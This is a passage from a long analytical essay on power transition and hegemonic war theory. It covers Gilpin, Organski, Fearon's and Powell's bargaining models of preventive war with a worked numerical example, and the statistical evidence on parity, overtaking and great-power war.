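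Athens was much better prepared. Its soil was so poor that nobody tried to seize the land, and refugees from wars elsewhere swelled its population. When the city could no longer feed itself from its own land, it began exporting manufactured goods in exchange for grain. A commercial elite that stood to gain from a navy and an empire replaced the landed aristocracy in government.

Sparta's economy depended on the forced labour of the helots, a subject population whose revolt the Spartan rulers feared above all. One revolt had already made Sparta withdraw from wider Greek affairs after the Persian wars. To compete with Athens in trade and at sea, the Spartans would have had to loosen the social order that kept the helots under control. The rulers' interests therefore prevented the reforms Sparta needed to keep its lead.

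The quarrel became a crisis over Megara, a city between Athens and the Peloponnese, the peninsula that Sparta dominated. Athens had banned Megara by decree from the harbours and markets of its empire. If Athens regained control of the city, it could reach into the Peloponnese and help the helots rebel. By this time the Spartans had decided to fight, and because they believed that Athens would only get stronger, they preferred to do it soon. They sent an ultimatum, and Athens chose war rather than accept it.

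Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked by then. Gilpin replies that this hardly matters, because the Spartans acted on what they believed. But if a mistaken belief can start the war, the theory is harder to test, because figures on actual growth will not reliably show when a leading state feels threatened.

Athens lost, but the war exhausted Sparta too. Macedon, a kingdom on the northern edge of the Greek world, benefited most and later dominated them both. The story fits Gilpin's theory closely because he took the theory from Thucydides, so it can illustrate the theory but cannot test it.

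### The limits Gilpin admits

Gilpin acknowledges that the theory cannot predict who will start a hegemonic war, when it will come or who will gain from it. He compares it to the theory of evolution, which in his view helps explain what has happened but makes no predictions that evidence could prove false. He was more hopeful in his 1981 book, where he wrote in a footnote that many of its ideas could in principle become testable hypotheses.

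Even so, the article claims that the theory has withstood the test of time better than any other generalisation about international relations. That is hard to accept, because if the theory makes no testable predictions, its survival is weak evidence that it is true.

Gilpin's own assessment of the early 1980s shows how hard the theory is to apply. Monteiro notes that Gilpin was writing when people expected the United States to decline relative to the Soviet Union. In his 1981 book, Gilpin found the classic symptoms of a declining power in the United States, including high inflation and heavy taxation, and named the Soviet Union as the one state that might take its place. Although he noticed that the Soviet economy and technology were developing slowly, he misjudged which country was closer to losing its position, and ten years later the Soviet Union had collapsed. He was cautiously optimistic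 that the two countries would avoid war, partly because of nuclear weapons.

### Where Gilpin and Organski disagree

Organski expects the challenger to attack, whereas Gilpin allows that either side might. In his 1981 book, Gilpin quotes the historian Shepard Clough, who found that the economically rising society attacked the declining one in every case he had reviewed. But Gilpin also writes that statesmen who saw a choice between decline and war have usually fought, and he names Sparta as the state that began the Peloponnesian War. In 1988 he is more cautious and says that historians disagree about who began it. A great war started by a satisfied leading state would count against Organski's theory. Gilpin's theory is compatible with either side starting the war, so evidence about who attacked can do little to confirm or refute it.

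Organski sees the danger in parity, a ratio between two states' power, while Gilpin sees it in disequilibrium, a gap between a state's power and its place in the order. A state could draw level with the leader without creating such a gap if the leader had already conceded it a matching share of territory and influence. A state with only half the leader's strength could still face a large gap if the order dated from a time when it was much weaker. Gilpin can therefore account for wars that break out well before or after parity. But he offers no scale for measuring the gap, which makes it easy to find a disequilibrium before any war that has already happened.

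Third, Organski and Gilpin disagree about whether a lead can last. Organski argues that a very populous leader might keep its position indefinitely once every country had industrialised. Gilpin expects every lead to erode, because leadership is expensive and helps to spread the leader's techniques to its rivals. Wohlforth (2014), in *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited*, likewise takes Gilpin to mean that no state can expect to lock in a favourable distribution of power, because being the leader tends to shift power to others.

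Gilpin agrees with the unipolar peace argument that a system with an unchallenged leader is stable, but he thinks that holding this position gradually erodes the leader's dominance and, with it, that stability. The speed of this process varies greatly. The Byzantine and Chinese empires each lasted about a thousand years and British leadership about a century, while American leadership seemed to him to be under severe strain after a few decades. He thinks the process has sped up because economies and technology now change faster. A leader that keeps innovating can still postpone its decline, as China did for centuries.

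The danger of war can also begin long before a rival reaches parity, because a dominant state that believes its lead is shrinking may fight while it is still ahead.

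## Why a shift in power can make peaceful bargains fail

A preventive war does great damage to both sides, and the rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weaker. In principle, the two governments could agree on terms that both prefer to fighting. A theory of preventive war has to explain why they fail to reach such an agreement.

Fearon (1995) pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that many accounts of war show why a government might expect to gain from fighting, but not why it couldn't negotiate for the same gain and avoid the losses of war.

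### Why war is a puzzle

Fearon illustrates the problem with two players who can share $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each player ($50 on average, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Now suppose one player has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A fight is worth $70 to the stronger player and less than nothing to the weaker one, so any split that gives the stronger player between $70 and $100 is better for both than fighting. The balance of power affects who gets more, but the cost of fighting leaves room for a deal whatever the odds. This is a problem for any theory that treats parity as dangerous in itself, because a settlement is no harder to find when power is equal than when it is unequal.

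The argument assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide whatever they are quarrelling over. Some disputes, such as those over which prince should take a throne, seem to allow no compromise. Fearon replies that governments can usually balance a deal with money or concessions on other matters. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

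Even so, rational governments may miss a bargain because they know things about their own strength or determination that they cannot credibly reveal. If both players in the example felt sure of winning, each would value a fight at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. They could try to compare their strength beforehand, but each has a reason to exaggerate. Before Japan went to war with Russia in 1904, many Russians thought poorly of Japan's forces. Japan could not change their minds just by saying its forces were good, and revealing its war plans would have made winning harder. Kugler and Zagare's overconfident leaders make the same kind of mistake, and Fearon's argument explains why diplomacy may not correct it.

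### When power and benefits do not match

*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) used this kind of uncertainty to compare the claims for balance and for preponderance. In its model, two states bargain over territory and either can attack. Both know the odds of victory, but neither knows how much the other minds the losses a war would bring. A state is "dissatisfied" if it expects more from fighting than from the territory it already holds. For example, suppose a state has an even chance of winning all the territory and would suffer war losses equal to a tenth of its value. The state then expects a war to be worth 40 per cent of the territory, so it is satisfied if it already holds 45 per cent and dissatisfied if it holds 20 per cent.

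If neither state is dissatisfied, neither can credibly threaten war and the border stays where it is. If one is dissatisfied, the other makes it an offer. A larger offer is more likely to keep the peace but leaves less for the state making it, so that state often takes some risk of war by offering too little to satisfy the most determined opponent.

The risk of war in this model therefore depends on the gap between a state's power and its share of the benefits. A state with a 90 per cent chance of winning is no threat if it already holds 90 per cent of the territory, and two equal states with equal shares are just as safe. As the gap widens, war generally becomes more likely. A weak state is more likely to accept any given demand, as Organski argued, but a strong state also demands more, as supporters of the balance of power feared.

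Powell notes that his model resembles Gilpin's theory. The model also defines Gilpin's "disequilibrium" more exactly, as the difference between what a state has and what it could expect to win by fighting. Parity has no special importance in the model, which counts against Organski, although Powell and Organski mean slightly different things by "dissatisfaction". Only Organski would call a state dissatisfied if it thinks the rules are unfair but expects to lose by fighting.

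The model has only two states, and their power never changes. If each also knew the other's costs, the satisfied state would always offer just enough to prevent a war. To explain preventive war without relying on uncertainty about costs, we need a model in which power can shift.

### Promises that a stronger state would break

In a commitment problem, a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep the terms once it is stronger. Suppose a rising state promises a declining leader that it will not ask for more than its present share. No court can enforce the promise. In a few years the rising state will be able to demand more, and the leader will give in because by then it would do even worse in a war. Both governments can foresee this, so the promise does little to reassure the leader. The leader has to choose between fighting now, while its odds are better, and accepting a settlement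 that will get worse for it.

Fearon emphasises that a leading state may fight even if it does not expect an attack, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" when its rival is stronger. On this reading, the United States fought the 1991 Gulf War because it worried that seizing Kuwait would give Iraq control of so much oil that it would have leverage over countries that depended on that oil, not because it expected Iraq to invade the United States.

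The two governments may understand each other's strength and aims perfectly and still be unable to agree. The leader would be safer if it could commit now to fighting next year rather than accepting harsher terms, because its rival would then gain nothing from being stronger. But the rival knows that when next year comes, the leader would rather give in than fight.

Preventive war differs from pre-emption, in which a government strikes because it thinks its enemy is about to attack. Levy explains in *Preventive War* that pre-emptors do not want a war but think they have no choice, while governments that act preventively want one soon, before the odds get worse.

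Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that war follows when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. The rising state can offer the declining state everything at stake in the current period. For later periods, it can credibly promise only what would be left after it took as much as it could win by fighting, since nobody would believe that it would settle for less. If the shift is large enough, this offer is worth less to the declining state than fighting now.

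Powell finds the same problem when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as a mountain pass. According to Fearon, the Finns refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in 1939 partly because they thought Stalin would use them to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts the military odds only slightly, but a concession that causes a large, sudden shift is dangerous. In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), Powell traces revolutions and civil wars to the same mechanism.

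### A worked model

A small model based on Fearon's compares these amounts. Two states divide a stake worth 1 each year. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole stake for good, and the declining state suffers a one-time loss of *c* from the fighting. That state's chance of winning is *p* this year and *q* from next year onwards. The discount factor, *d*, is what a benefit of 1 next year is worth today.

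Holding the whole stake for ever is worth 1/(1 − *d*), which is 10 if *d* is 0.9. Fighting now is therefore worth *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is the whole stake. From next year the rising state will offer just enough to prevent a war, which is *q*/(1 − *d*) − *c*. War follows when

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d*[*q*/(1 − *d*) − *c*]

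The amount in square brackets cannot fall below zero, because a state can always yield instead of fighting. The table gives four cases in which *d* is 0.9 and *c* is 1.

| Chance of winning now (*p*) | Chance from next year (*q*) | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 4.60 | Peace |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 7.00 | 4.60 | War |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 7.00 | 7.12 | Peace |
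| 0.95 | 0.85 | 8.50 | 7.75 | War |

In this model, a steady balance of power never leads to war, because a state loses nothing by waiting if its odds will be the same next year. Steady parity is therefore peaceful, assuming equal power means an even chance of winning. But a leader whose chance of winning is about to fall from 0.95 to 0.85 goes to war because its lead is shrinking fast, even though parity is still far off and it would very probably win next year too.

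Rearranging the condition shows why. With these values of *d* and *c*, and as long as *q* is at least 0.1, war follows when

9(*p* − *q*) > (1 − *p*) + 0.1

The left side is what the declining state loses in later years by letting its odds get worse. On the right, 1 − *p* is the most that the rising state can offer this year beyond what its opponent could expect to gain by fighting, and 0.1 is the gain from putting off the cost of a war for a year. A very strong leader will accept less decline because it could already take almost everything by force, which leaves its rival little extra to offer. A state with even odds will accept a fall of almost 7 percentage points in its chance of winning in one year, but a state with a 95 per cent chance will accept a fall of less than 2.

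The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 leads to war if it happens in a single year, but not if it is spread over 15 years at 0.02 a year, because the rising state can then compensate its rival for each small loss as it comes.

These results depend partly on which side has more bargaining power. Here the rising state makes the demands, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's 2006 version, the declining state makes the offers. Suppose it keeps the whole saving and war also costs the rising state 1. Peace would then be worth 9.55 to the leader whose chance of winning falls from 0.95 to 0.85, so that leader would not fight. A leader whose chance falls from 0.8 to 0.5 would still fight, because war would be worth 7 to it and peace 6.4. A shrinking lead can therefore cause war in either version, but it must shrink faster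 if the leader has more bargaining power.

A higher cost of war does little to keep the peace unless it is very high. It makes fighting now less attractive to the declining state, but it also worsens the settlement that state can expect next year, because the rising state can demand more from an opponent with more to lose from war. A declining state whose chance of winning is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.5 would prefer peace only if *c* reached 7, or seven years' worth of the entire stake, though a nuclear war could easily cost more than that.

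Powell thinks it more natural to assume that war permanently destroys a fixed fraction of the stake. On that assumption, if a war destroyed a fifth of the stake and both governments valued the future almost as much as the present, the chance of winning would have to shift by more than 25 percentage points in one period for bargaining to fail. Powell accepts in a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that the required shift may look implausibly large. States can often offset part of a shift by spending more on arms, and he leaves open how much conflict the mechanism explains.

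### German fears of Russia before 1914

Germany was rising relative to Britain before the First World War, but its leaders believed they were losing ground to Russia. Levy reports that German military leaders expected to be able to beat Russia alone for years to come. But Russia was reforming its army and modernising its railways, and the Germans feared that by 1917 they might be unable to win a two-front war against Russia and its ally France.

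Even if a stronger Russia had never attacked Germany, it could have followed a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Austrian and German leaders thought would threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia had a reason to promise restraint if it feared a preventive attack. But once its army was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with more pressure, whatever Russia had promised. Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

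Levy, citing the historian Fritz Fischer, holds that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Fearon finds that they accepted a serious risk of war but seem to have hoped, when the crisis began, that Russia would back down. If Fearon is right, fear of decline made them readier to gamble but did not produce the war on its own. Levy, writing about preventive war in general, likewise knows of no case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself to cause a war.

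Russia's growth also weakens the standard example of Organski's theory, Germany's rise past Britain. Germany did overtake Britain before the war, but a German government that feared Russia's growth would have had a reason to fight in 1914 even if Britain had stayed well ahead. We cannot tell from the ratio of German to British power which change mattered more.

Governments often let a rival grow stronger. Levy points out that Britain did not fight the United States in the late nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from acquiring nuclear weapons. He expects preventive war to be more likely when a shift looks permanent or fast, or is about to carry the rival past an important military threshold. A declining state that can find allies or rebuild its own strength has less reason to fight. In the mid-1930s, for example, British leaders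 thought Germany's growing advantage would be temporary and chose appeasement.

### When a state chooses to shift the balance

Governments might avoid war over a coming shift in power by negotiating about the shift itself. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) shows that shifts never lead to war when both sides have full information and can bargain over the sources of their power. A rising state could abandon a weapons programme or accept a demilitarised zone. Fearon sees a similar purpose in the old European diplomatic practice of expecting a state that gained territory to let others make compensating gains. This remedy suits armies and territory better than economic growth, because a country can hardly transfer its productivity to a rival.

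*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (Monteiro) adds that economic growth rarely shifts power so quickly. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Kocher) gives the example of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s, when their economies were growing fast compared with that of the United States. Neither country built a powerful military or acquired nuclear weapons, and the United States did not treat them as security threats.

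New weapons usually take years to build, so a rival that sees a state arming can attack before they are ready. If the weapons would bring a large and rapid shift in power, the threat of such an attack deters the state from starting the programme. In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace therefore holds when rivals can see whether a state is arming.

If the state can hide the programme, it may hope to finish the weapons before its rivals find out. Because the rivals know this, they may attack a state that is not arming. Debs and Monteiro (2016) set out the conditions in an online appendix to the article. Suppose arming costs a state 4 and would bring it gains worth 10 if undetected, but its rival would attack if it discovered the programme. Arming is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 60 per cent.

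When detection is worse than that, neither side can safely follow a fixed policy. If the state never armed, its rival would have no reason to attack, so the state would gain by arming in secret. If it always armed, the rival would always attack. In the model, the state therefore arms only sometimes. The rival sometimes attacks without having seen any sign of a programme, and some of these attacks are mistakes. Better detection lowers both the chance of war and the proportion of wars that are mistaken, so a government may be safer if it lets others inspect what it is building. The same reasoning may apply to AI programmes whose progress rivals cannot easily observe.

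Debs and Monteiro use the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their main case. Iraq's government was not building nuclear weapons, but the United States could not be sure of that. The political scientist David Lake, quoted in a comment under Kocher's essay, objects that there was little uncertainty, because American officials were convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. The objection has some force, because being certain of something false is different from weighing the odds correctly and attacking anyway. Secrecy can make both mistakes possible, but the model covers only leaders who weigh the odds correctly.

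Kocher applies the theory to China and concludes that the United States could deter it from building a navy with global reach, because the work would take decades and everyone could see it. But the threat of attack deters China only if the United States would gain more than it lost by attacking. In the formal results of Debs and Monteiro, a state arms openly when its rival would lose too much by attacking, and the rival lets it. A nuclear-armed state such as China may well be in that position, in which case peace would hold but the balance of power would shift.

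### Replies from power transition theory

Power transition theorists can object that these models leave out what a rising state wants. The models of preventive war assume that a rising state will use its new strength to take as much as it can. Organski thought a rising state satisfied with the existing order would not, and he used this to explain why the United States had taken over from Britain without attacking it. A leader who knows that a rival will leave the existing division alone loses little by waiting. Fearon would answer that a state is tempted to ask for more as it grows stronger, so its current goodwill is no guarantee.

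The leader may also be able to find out what its rival wants. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, models a declining state that is unsure whether its interests conflict with those of a rising state. If the declining state practises limited containment, a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to cooperate, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In this model, even a large shift in power makes preventive war rational only if the declining state knows that the two states' goals are incompatible. This fits Organski's view that a state's growth is dangerous only if the state is also dissatisfied.

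Another difficulty is that the worked model lets the winner keep the stake for good. If the loser recovers within about twenty years, as Organski and Kugler's phoenix factor suggests, victory is worth less. How much less depends on how far ahead governments look. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first twenty years account for 88 per cent of the value of holding the stake for ever, so a temporary victory is almost as good as a permanent one. At 0.99, they account for only 18 per cent. The phoenix factor therefore gives governments that plan for the very long term a strong reason to avoid preventive war, but it might not deter a government that cares mainly about the next decade or two.

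Debs and Monteiro argue that growth rarely shifts power quickly, which may suggest that Organski's latecomers are less dangerous. Organski and Kugler could answer that political capacity can rise much faster than output, as it did in China after 1949.

They could also point out that history offers few examples of steady parity. A challenger usually reaches parity by growing faster than the leader, so parity and a shift in power, which the model separates, tend to occur together. Levy's argument gives this reply some support. He expects complete power transitions to cause more wars than limited shifts because the rising state's eventual advantage is larger.

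Power transition theory has more trouble explaining who attacks. Even if a leading state that expects worse terms later counts as dissatisfied, it may start the war well before parity, when the theory in its usual form predicts peace. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to look at how fast the balance of power was changing and which side wanted to fight, as well as how equal the two states were.

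## What the historical record shows about parity, preponderance and war

Organski and Kugler first tested power transition theory on historical cases in *The War Ledger* and tabulated the results again in 1989. Each case is a pair of leading powers followed for about twenty years, and the outcome is whether they fought a major war against each other in that time.

| Balance between the two states | Cases | Major wars |
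|---|---|---|
| One state preponderant | 4 | 0 |
| Parity, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Parity, with overtaking | 10 | 5 |

The link between overtaking and war is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the five wars were distributed at random among the 20 cases, all five would land in the overtaking row only 1.6 per cent of the time. But the unipolar peace argument depends on the top row, and its four peaceful cases are too few to show that a large lead keeps the peace. The same random distribution would leave that row without a war 28 per cent of the time. Even if a preponderant leader ran a one-in-three risk of war in each case, all four would pass peacefully about 20 per cent of the time.

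The cases also depend on one another, because a world war sets many pairs of states against each other at once, so one crisis can add several wars to the table. If only three of the five wars were separate events, all three would fall in the overtaking row by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

### Parity without overtaking

In *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, Houweling and Siccama (1988) had serious objections to Organski and Kugler's procedure and repeated the test with a different index of power. They still found that war is associated with one power overtaking another, and they found this among all the major powers, whereas Organski and Kugler had found it only among the few strongest.

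Houweling and Siccama (1992), in *Escalation to world war*, divided the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight periods, most about twenty years long, and sorted the pairs of major powers in each period into three groups. They called a pair unequal if the two states' shares of power differed by 20 per cent or more. The table shows their counts of the pairs in each group that went to war.

| Balance between the two states | All major powers | Three or four strongest |
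|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 17 of 75 (23%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Equal, no overtaking | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Overtaking | 12 of 26 (46%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

War was at least twice as likely when one state overtook another in power, but pairs of states that stayed equal fought about as often as pairs that stayed unequal. This is more consistent with bargaining models, in which a stable distribution of power is safe whatever the ratio, than with the idea that equality is itself dangerous.

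About half of the pairs that fought were unequal, which counts against the unipolar peace argument. But a 20 per cent difference is far short of preponderance, so the unequal group includes many pairs in which the weaker state could reasonably hope to win. World wars also add unequal pairs that had little quarrel of their own, such as Britain and Austria-Hungary in 1914. Still, there is no sign in these figures that a moderate lead protects the state that has it.

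Some of the overtakings result from the coding rules. Houweling and Siccama counted a state that joined the list of major powers as having overtaken every member with a lower score. China joined the list in 1950, the year it entered the Korean War, so its "overtaking" and its war date from the same few months.

### Whether war comes before or after overtaking

In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler moved the expected attack from shortly before the challenger overtakes the dominant power to some time afterward. The timing matters because a war that starts before the overtaking cannot be an effect of it, although both governments may have expected the overtaking.

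Tests that use twenty-year periods cannot settle whether war comes before or after an overtaking, because they count the two as a match if both fall in the same period, whichever came first. Houweling and Siccama call their own design "rather primitive" and admit that there is no general theory of how long states should take to respond.

The war between Prussia and Austria in 1866 seems to have begun before Prussia overtook Austria. Moul (1985), in *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, tested the idea that neighbouring European great powers fight as they approach parity. On his index without energy consumption, Prussia had 65 per cent of Austria's strength in 1860 and 95 per cent in 1865, the year before it attacked. But Prussia burned far more coal than Austria, so on an index that included energy, Prussia would have overtaken Austria earlier, perhaps before the war.

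Measuring power by warships leads to yet another conclusion, that one leader replaces another during a major war. In 1983 William Thompson examined the theory by comparing trends in the main contenders' naval strength, without a formal statistical test. The longer series he compiled with George Modelski covers five centuries and five periods of what they call global war. By their standard, a world power must own at least half of the large warships. One state reached that level in each of the five war periods, and no state reached it for the first time in the years between.

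Houweling and Siccama object that this result is nearly true by definition, because Modelski and Thompson seem to identify global wars partly by the naval concentration those wars produce. They also note that a leader's navy declines later than its economy. A challenger could therefore pass the leader in output before a war but in warships only during it, in which case each side of the dispute would be right about the measure it uses.

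Alliances also make it harder to date when a rising state overtakes its rival. Kim and Morrow (1992) find that measures of a state's strength have to include support from its allies. Declining states look for allies, so a rising state may overtake its rival years before it overtakes the rival's coalition. Germany had a larger economy than Britain by 1913, but by then Britain had settled its disputes with France and Russia.

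Kim and Morrow also doubt that overtaking has any special importance. In their model, a predictable shift that takes the rising state to 70 per cent of its rival's strength should affect the rising state's demands in the same way as one that takes it to 100 or 130 per cent. The rising state is more willing to fight if it is more dissatisfied, is more willing to take risks and expects war to do it less damage. Since no government would knowingly start a long and ruinous war under these conditions, they conclude that shifts in power cause small wars, some of which then grow. The First World War began with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland.

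Whether a small war grows depends on whether other great powers have reasons to join. Kim and Morrow think those reasons must come from either one issue that matters to all of them, such as the French Revolution, or a chain of linked disputes, such as the territorial quarrels before 1914. If they are right, the power ratio between two states can't predict how large a war will become, which is what Organski and Gilpin most wanted to explain.

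In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) assess power transition research as a whole by the standard of the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos thought a research programme healthy if changes to its theory lead to new predictions that succeed, and degenerating if the changes only explain away failures. DiCicco and Levy judge power transition research mostly healthy, but see signs of degeneration in its treatment of when wars start, who starts them and why.

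### The speed of the shift

Some results concern changes in states' relative power rather than the ratio of power between them. Charles Doran proposed that states are most likely to go to war at critical points in the curve of their relative power, which are peaks, troughs and the points where growth starts to slow down or speed up. In the results that Houweling and Siccama reproduce, states went to war in 11 of the 20 cases with a critical point and in none of the 16 without one.

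This pattern is stronger than the one for overtaking, and it fits a theory in which governments react to a change in their prospects. But a curve can bend in several ways within twenty years, and more than half of the cases in this sample had a critical point. A government may also be unable to tell a lasting slowdown from a few bad years at the time, which weakens the idea that it was reacting to the bend.

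Fogg's (2009) master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, tested speed more directly. It used more than 571,000 observations covering nearly all pairs of states from 1821 to 2001. Fogg measured power with the Correlates of War index, the six-part index by Singer and colleagues that Organski and Kugler criticised. Fogg weighted each pair by how much the two states mattered to each other, based on their power and the distance between them, so France and Germany count for much more than Oman and Venezuela.

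Fogg found that faster shifts in power made war more likely. In theory, the effect could have gone either way, because a fast shift gives the declining state less time to act, while a slow one keeps the two states near parity for longer and gives them more occasions to fight. He also found that the dissatisfied state does not always, or even usually, provoke the war. This contradicts the standard version of Organski's theory and agrees with the preventive-war models.

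The sample is less informative than its size suggests, because fewer than a hundred wars between states took place in those 180 years and one year of peace between two countries is nearly the same as the next. Fogg's regressions also include power and relevance but no measure of dissatisfaction, so they cannot show whether a fast-growing state that accepts the existing order is dangerous.

### Measuring dissatisfaction, and looking beyond the great powers

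Lemke and Werner tried to measure dissatisfaction before a war begins. In *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996), they looked for military build-ups well beyond a state's usual pattern. They treated a challenger as committed to changing the status quo if its build-up exceeded the leading state's. War was significantly more likely when parity and such a build-up occurred together.

Researchers can observe this measure in peacetime, but a government may arm because it is frightened. Germany feared Russia before 1914, and a German build-up would count as dissatisfaction with the international order whether Germany meant to overturn that order or to survive. States also arm when they have already decided to fight, in which case the build-up predicts war only because it is part of the preparation.

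Other researchers have judged whether a state is satisfied with the international rules by how closely its alliances or form of government resemble the leading state's. These measures avoid inferring motives from arms, but they assume that a state with different allies or a different form of government is dissatisfied with the rules.

In 1992, Houweling and Siccama knew of no study of what states undergoing a power transition had said about their position. Without that evidence, one cannot tell whether overtaking itself leads governments to fight or only makes them ready to fight when something else provokes them.

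Lemke and Werner's other innovation was to divide the world into local hierarchies, each with its own leading state and status quo. They estimated how quickly an army's strength declined with distance, allowing for terrain, to determine which states could reach each other. The method drew on sources such as missionaries' records for travel speeds in earlier periods.

In *Regions of War and Peace*, Lemke (2002) applied the method to Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America. Parity and dissatisfaction are associated with war in all four regions, but they raise the risk by different amounts, probably because the regions have developed at different speeds. These results are valuable because most of the wars are unrelated to the few great-power cases on which Organski built the theory.

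However, the boundaries can separate states that fight each other. China and India fall into different regions because the Himalayas lie between them, yet they fought a war in 1962, when, according to one study that Fogg cites, they were near parity. A measure that declines gradually with distance, like Fogg's, avoids this problem, but it leaves out the idea of a local order that one state leads and another resents.

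De Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997) tested power transition theory with both GDP and the Correlates of War index, and Fogg reports that they found support for it with either measure. More recent work has moved towards other explanations of why rising powers fight. Gill-Tiney (2023), in *Rising Powers, Subordinate Monopolization, and Major Interstate War*, combines a quantitative analysis of rising powers' disputes from 1816 to 2010 with historical studies of imperial expansion and of the Middle East during the Cold War. As the title indicates, the thesis considers control of weaker states as well as the relative power of strong ones.

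### Lebow and Valentino's objection

Lebow and Valentino find little support for any of power transition theory's main empirical implications. They argue that one state has not usually dominated the others and that power transitions are remarkably rare. If they are right, the theory attributes major wars to an event that has hardly ever happened.

On this last point they seem to disagree with Houweling and Siccama, who counted 26 pairs with an overtaking in 160 years. The difference arises largely because Houweling and Siccama included any major power that passed any other, as well as the new arrivals on the list. Challengers pass the leading state much less often.

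Defenders of the theory can therefore answer that overtaking is common enough to study once researchers look at all the major powers, or at Lemke's regions. Including these cases makes statistical tests possible but weakens the theory's explanation for war. In Organski's account, the challenger fights because the leading state's order treats it unfairly. When Japan passed France between the world wars, neither country led the system or had written its rules, so resentment of a leader's order can't explain why their changing places should matter. Fear of worse terms later or uncertainty about which side was stronger could explain it. Fogg cites William Reed's argument that such uncertainty is greatest near parity.

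The objection also limits what we can learn from the record about a single superpower. If leading states have rarely dominated the others, history contains few examples of preponderance, and the four cases in Kugler and Organski's table are about as many as we should expect.

### The peaceful American succession to Britain

The United States passed Britain in output in the early 1870s, according to the widely used estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison. It passed Britain on the Correlates of War index near the end of the century. The two countries quarrelled during those decades, most seriously in 1895 over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, but they did not fight.

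Organski explains this by saying that the United States was satisfied with the British order. The evidence is mixed. The United States kept high tariffs while Britain promoted free trade, and it wanted European powers to have less say in the Americas. It also began to build a modern battle fleet, which would count as a sign of dissatisfaction under Lemke and Werner's method if the build-up exceeded Britain's.

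Other explanations are at least as plausible. An ocean separated the two countries, although the United States could threaten Canada, a British possession, by land. Britain also had a more urgent rival in Germany, and it could give way in the Caribbean without endangering itself at home. If that was the reason for the peace, we can learn little from it about a leading state that has only one serious rival and regards every concession as a loss to that rival.

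The case also shows how a change of method can turn an exception into support for the theory. When Houweling and Siccama compare pairs of states, they count the Anglo-American overtaking as one that did not lead to war. They then test whether each state involved in an overtaking went to war with any top-ranking power. Britain and the United States now both count in the theory's favour for 1896 to 1914, because both fought Germany.

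In the second test, 14 of the 20 cases in which a state was involved in an overtaking also involved war, compared with 2 of the 8 other cases. Houweling and Siccama explain the six overtaking cases without war separately. Two of the states were allies, three had nuclear weapons, and Russia had just finished another war and had trouble at home. Each explanation is reasonable, but a theory is difficult to refute if its supporters can add a new explanation for every exception.

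### The American lead in 1913

In 1913, the year before the First World War began, the United States produced 36.0 per cent of the major powers' combined output. Germany was second with 17.0 per cent, or 47 per cent of the American figure. The United States was about as far ahead of Germany in output as it would later be of the Soviet Union at the Soviet peak.

This is the most direct historical challenge to the claim that a large lead prevents great-power war. Defenders can reply that the United States was not yet the leading state in the relevant sense, because it had a small army, no European allies and little wish to manage European politics. On this view, Britain still had that role, and Germany had caught up with it. The reply is fair, but it changes the theory by defining power as output that a government has turned into armed force and is known to be willing to use. An economic lead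 alone then does not guarantee peace.

Willingness might matter because, as Houweling and Siccama suggest, wars between two states spread into world wars when no state is strong enough to stop them. By their figures, Britain's share of power in both 1914 and 1939 was the lowest it had been since 1816. In 1875 Britain and Russia had warned Bismarck against further expansion at France's expense. But in July 1914 Britain waited, fearing that a promise of support would embolden France and Russia and that a promise to stay out would embolden Germany.

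Two world wars are weak evidence for a general rule about the concentration of power, but they suggest that what states expect the strongest state to do in a crisis affects whether they risk war. The United States eventually entered both wars with decisive effect, but German leaders in 1914 had little reason to plan around a large American army that had not yet been raised.

### How the choice of index moves the dates

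Every result so far depends on a measure of power, and scholars have not agreed on one. Drezner (2019) observes that scholars of international relations treat power as their defining concept without agreeing on what it means. Chan, in *So What about a Power Shift*, points out that power must be defined before it can be measured, and distinguishes stocks of resources from a government's capacity to use them in policy.

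Even a single index can measure different things over time. Moul's index starts with iron production and soldiers, then adds military spending in 1822, energy consumption in 1860 and steel in 1880, so a state's score may jump because the components have changed. For the Crimean War, Moul also had to allow for the distance that British and French forces travelled. He arrived at a ratio of 1.22 between the two sides and acknowledged that the figure was arbitrary, if reasonable.

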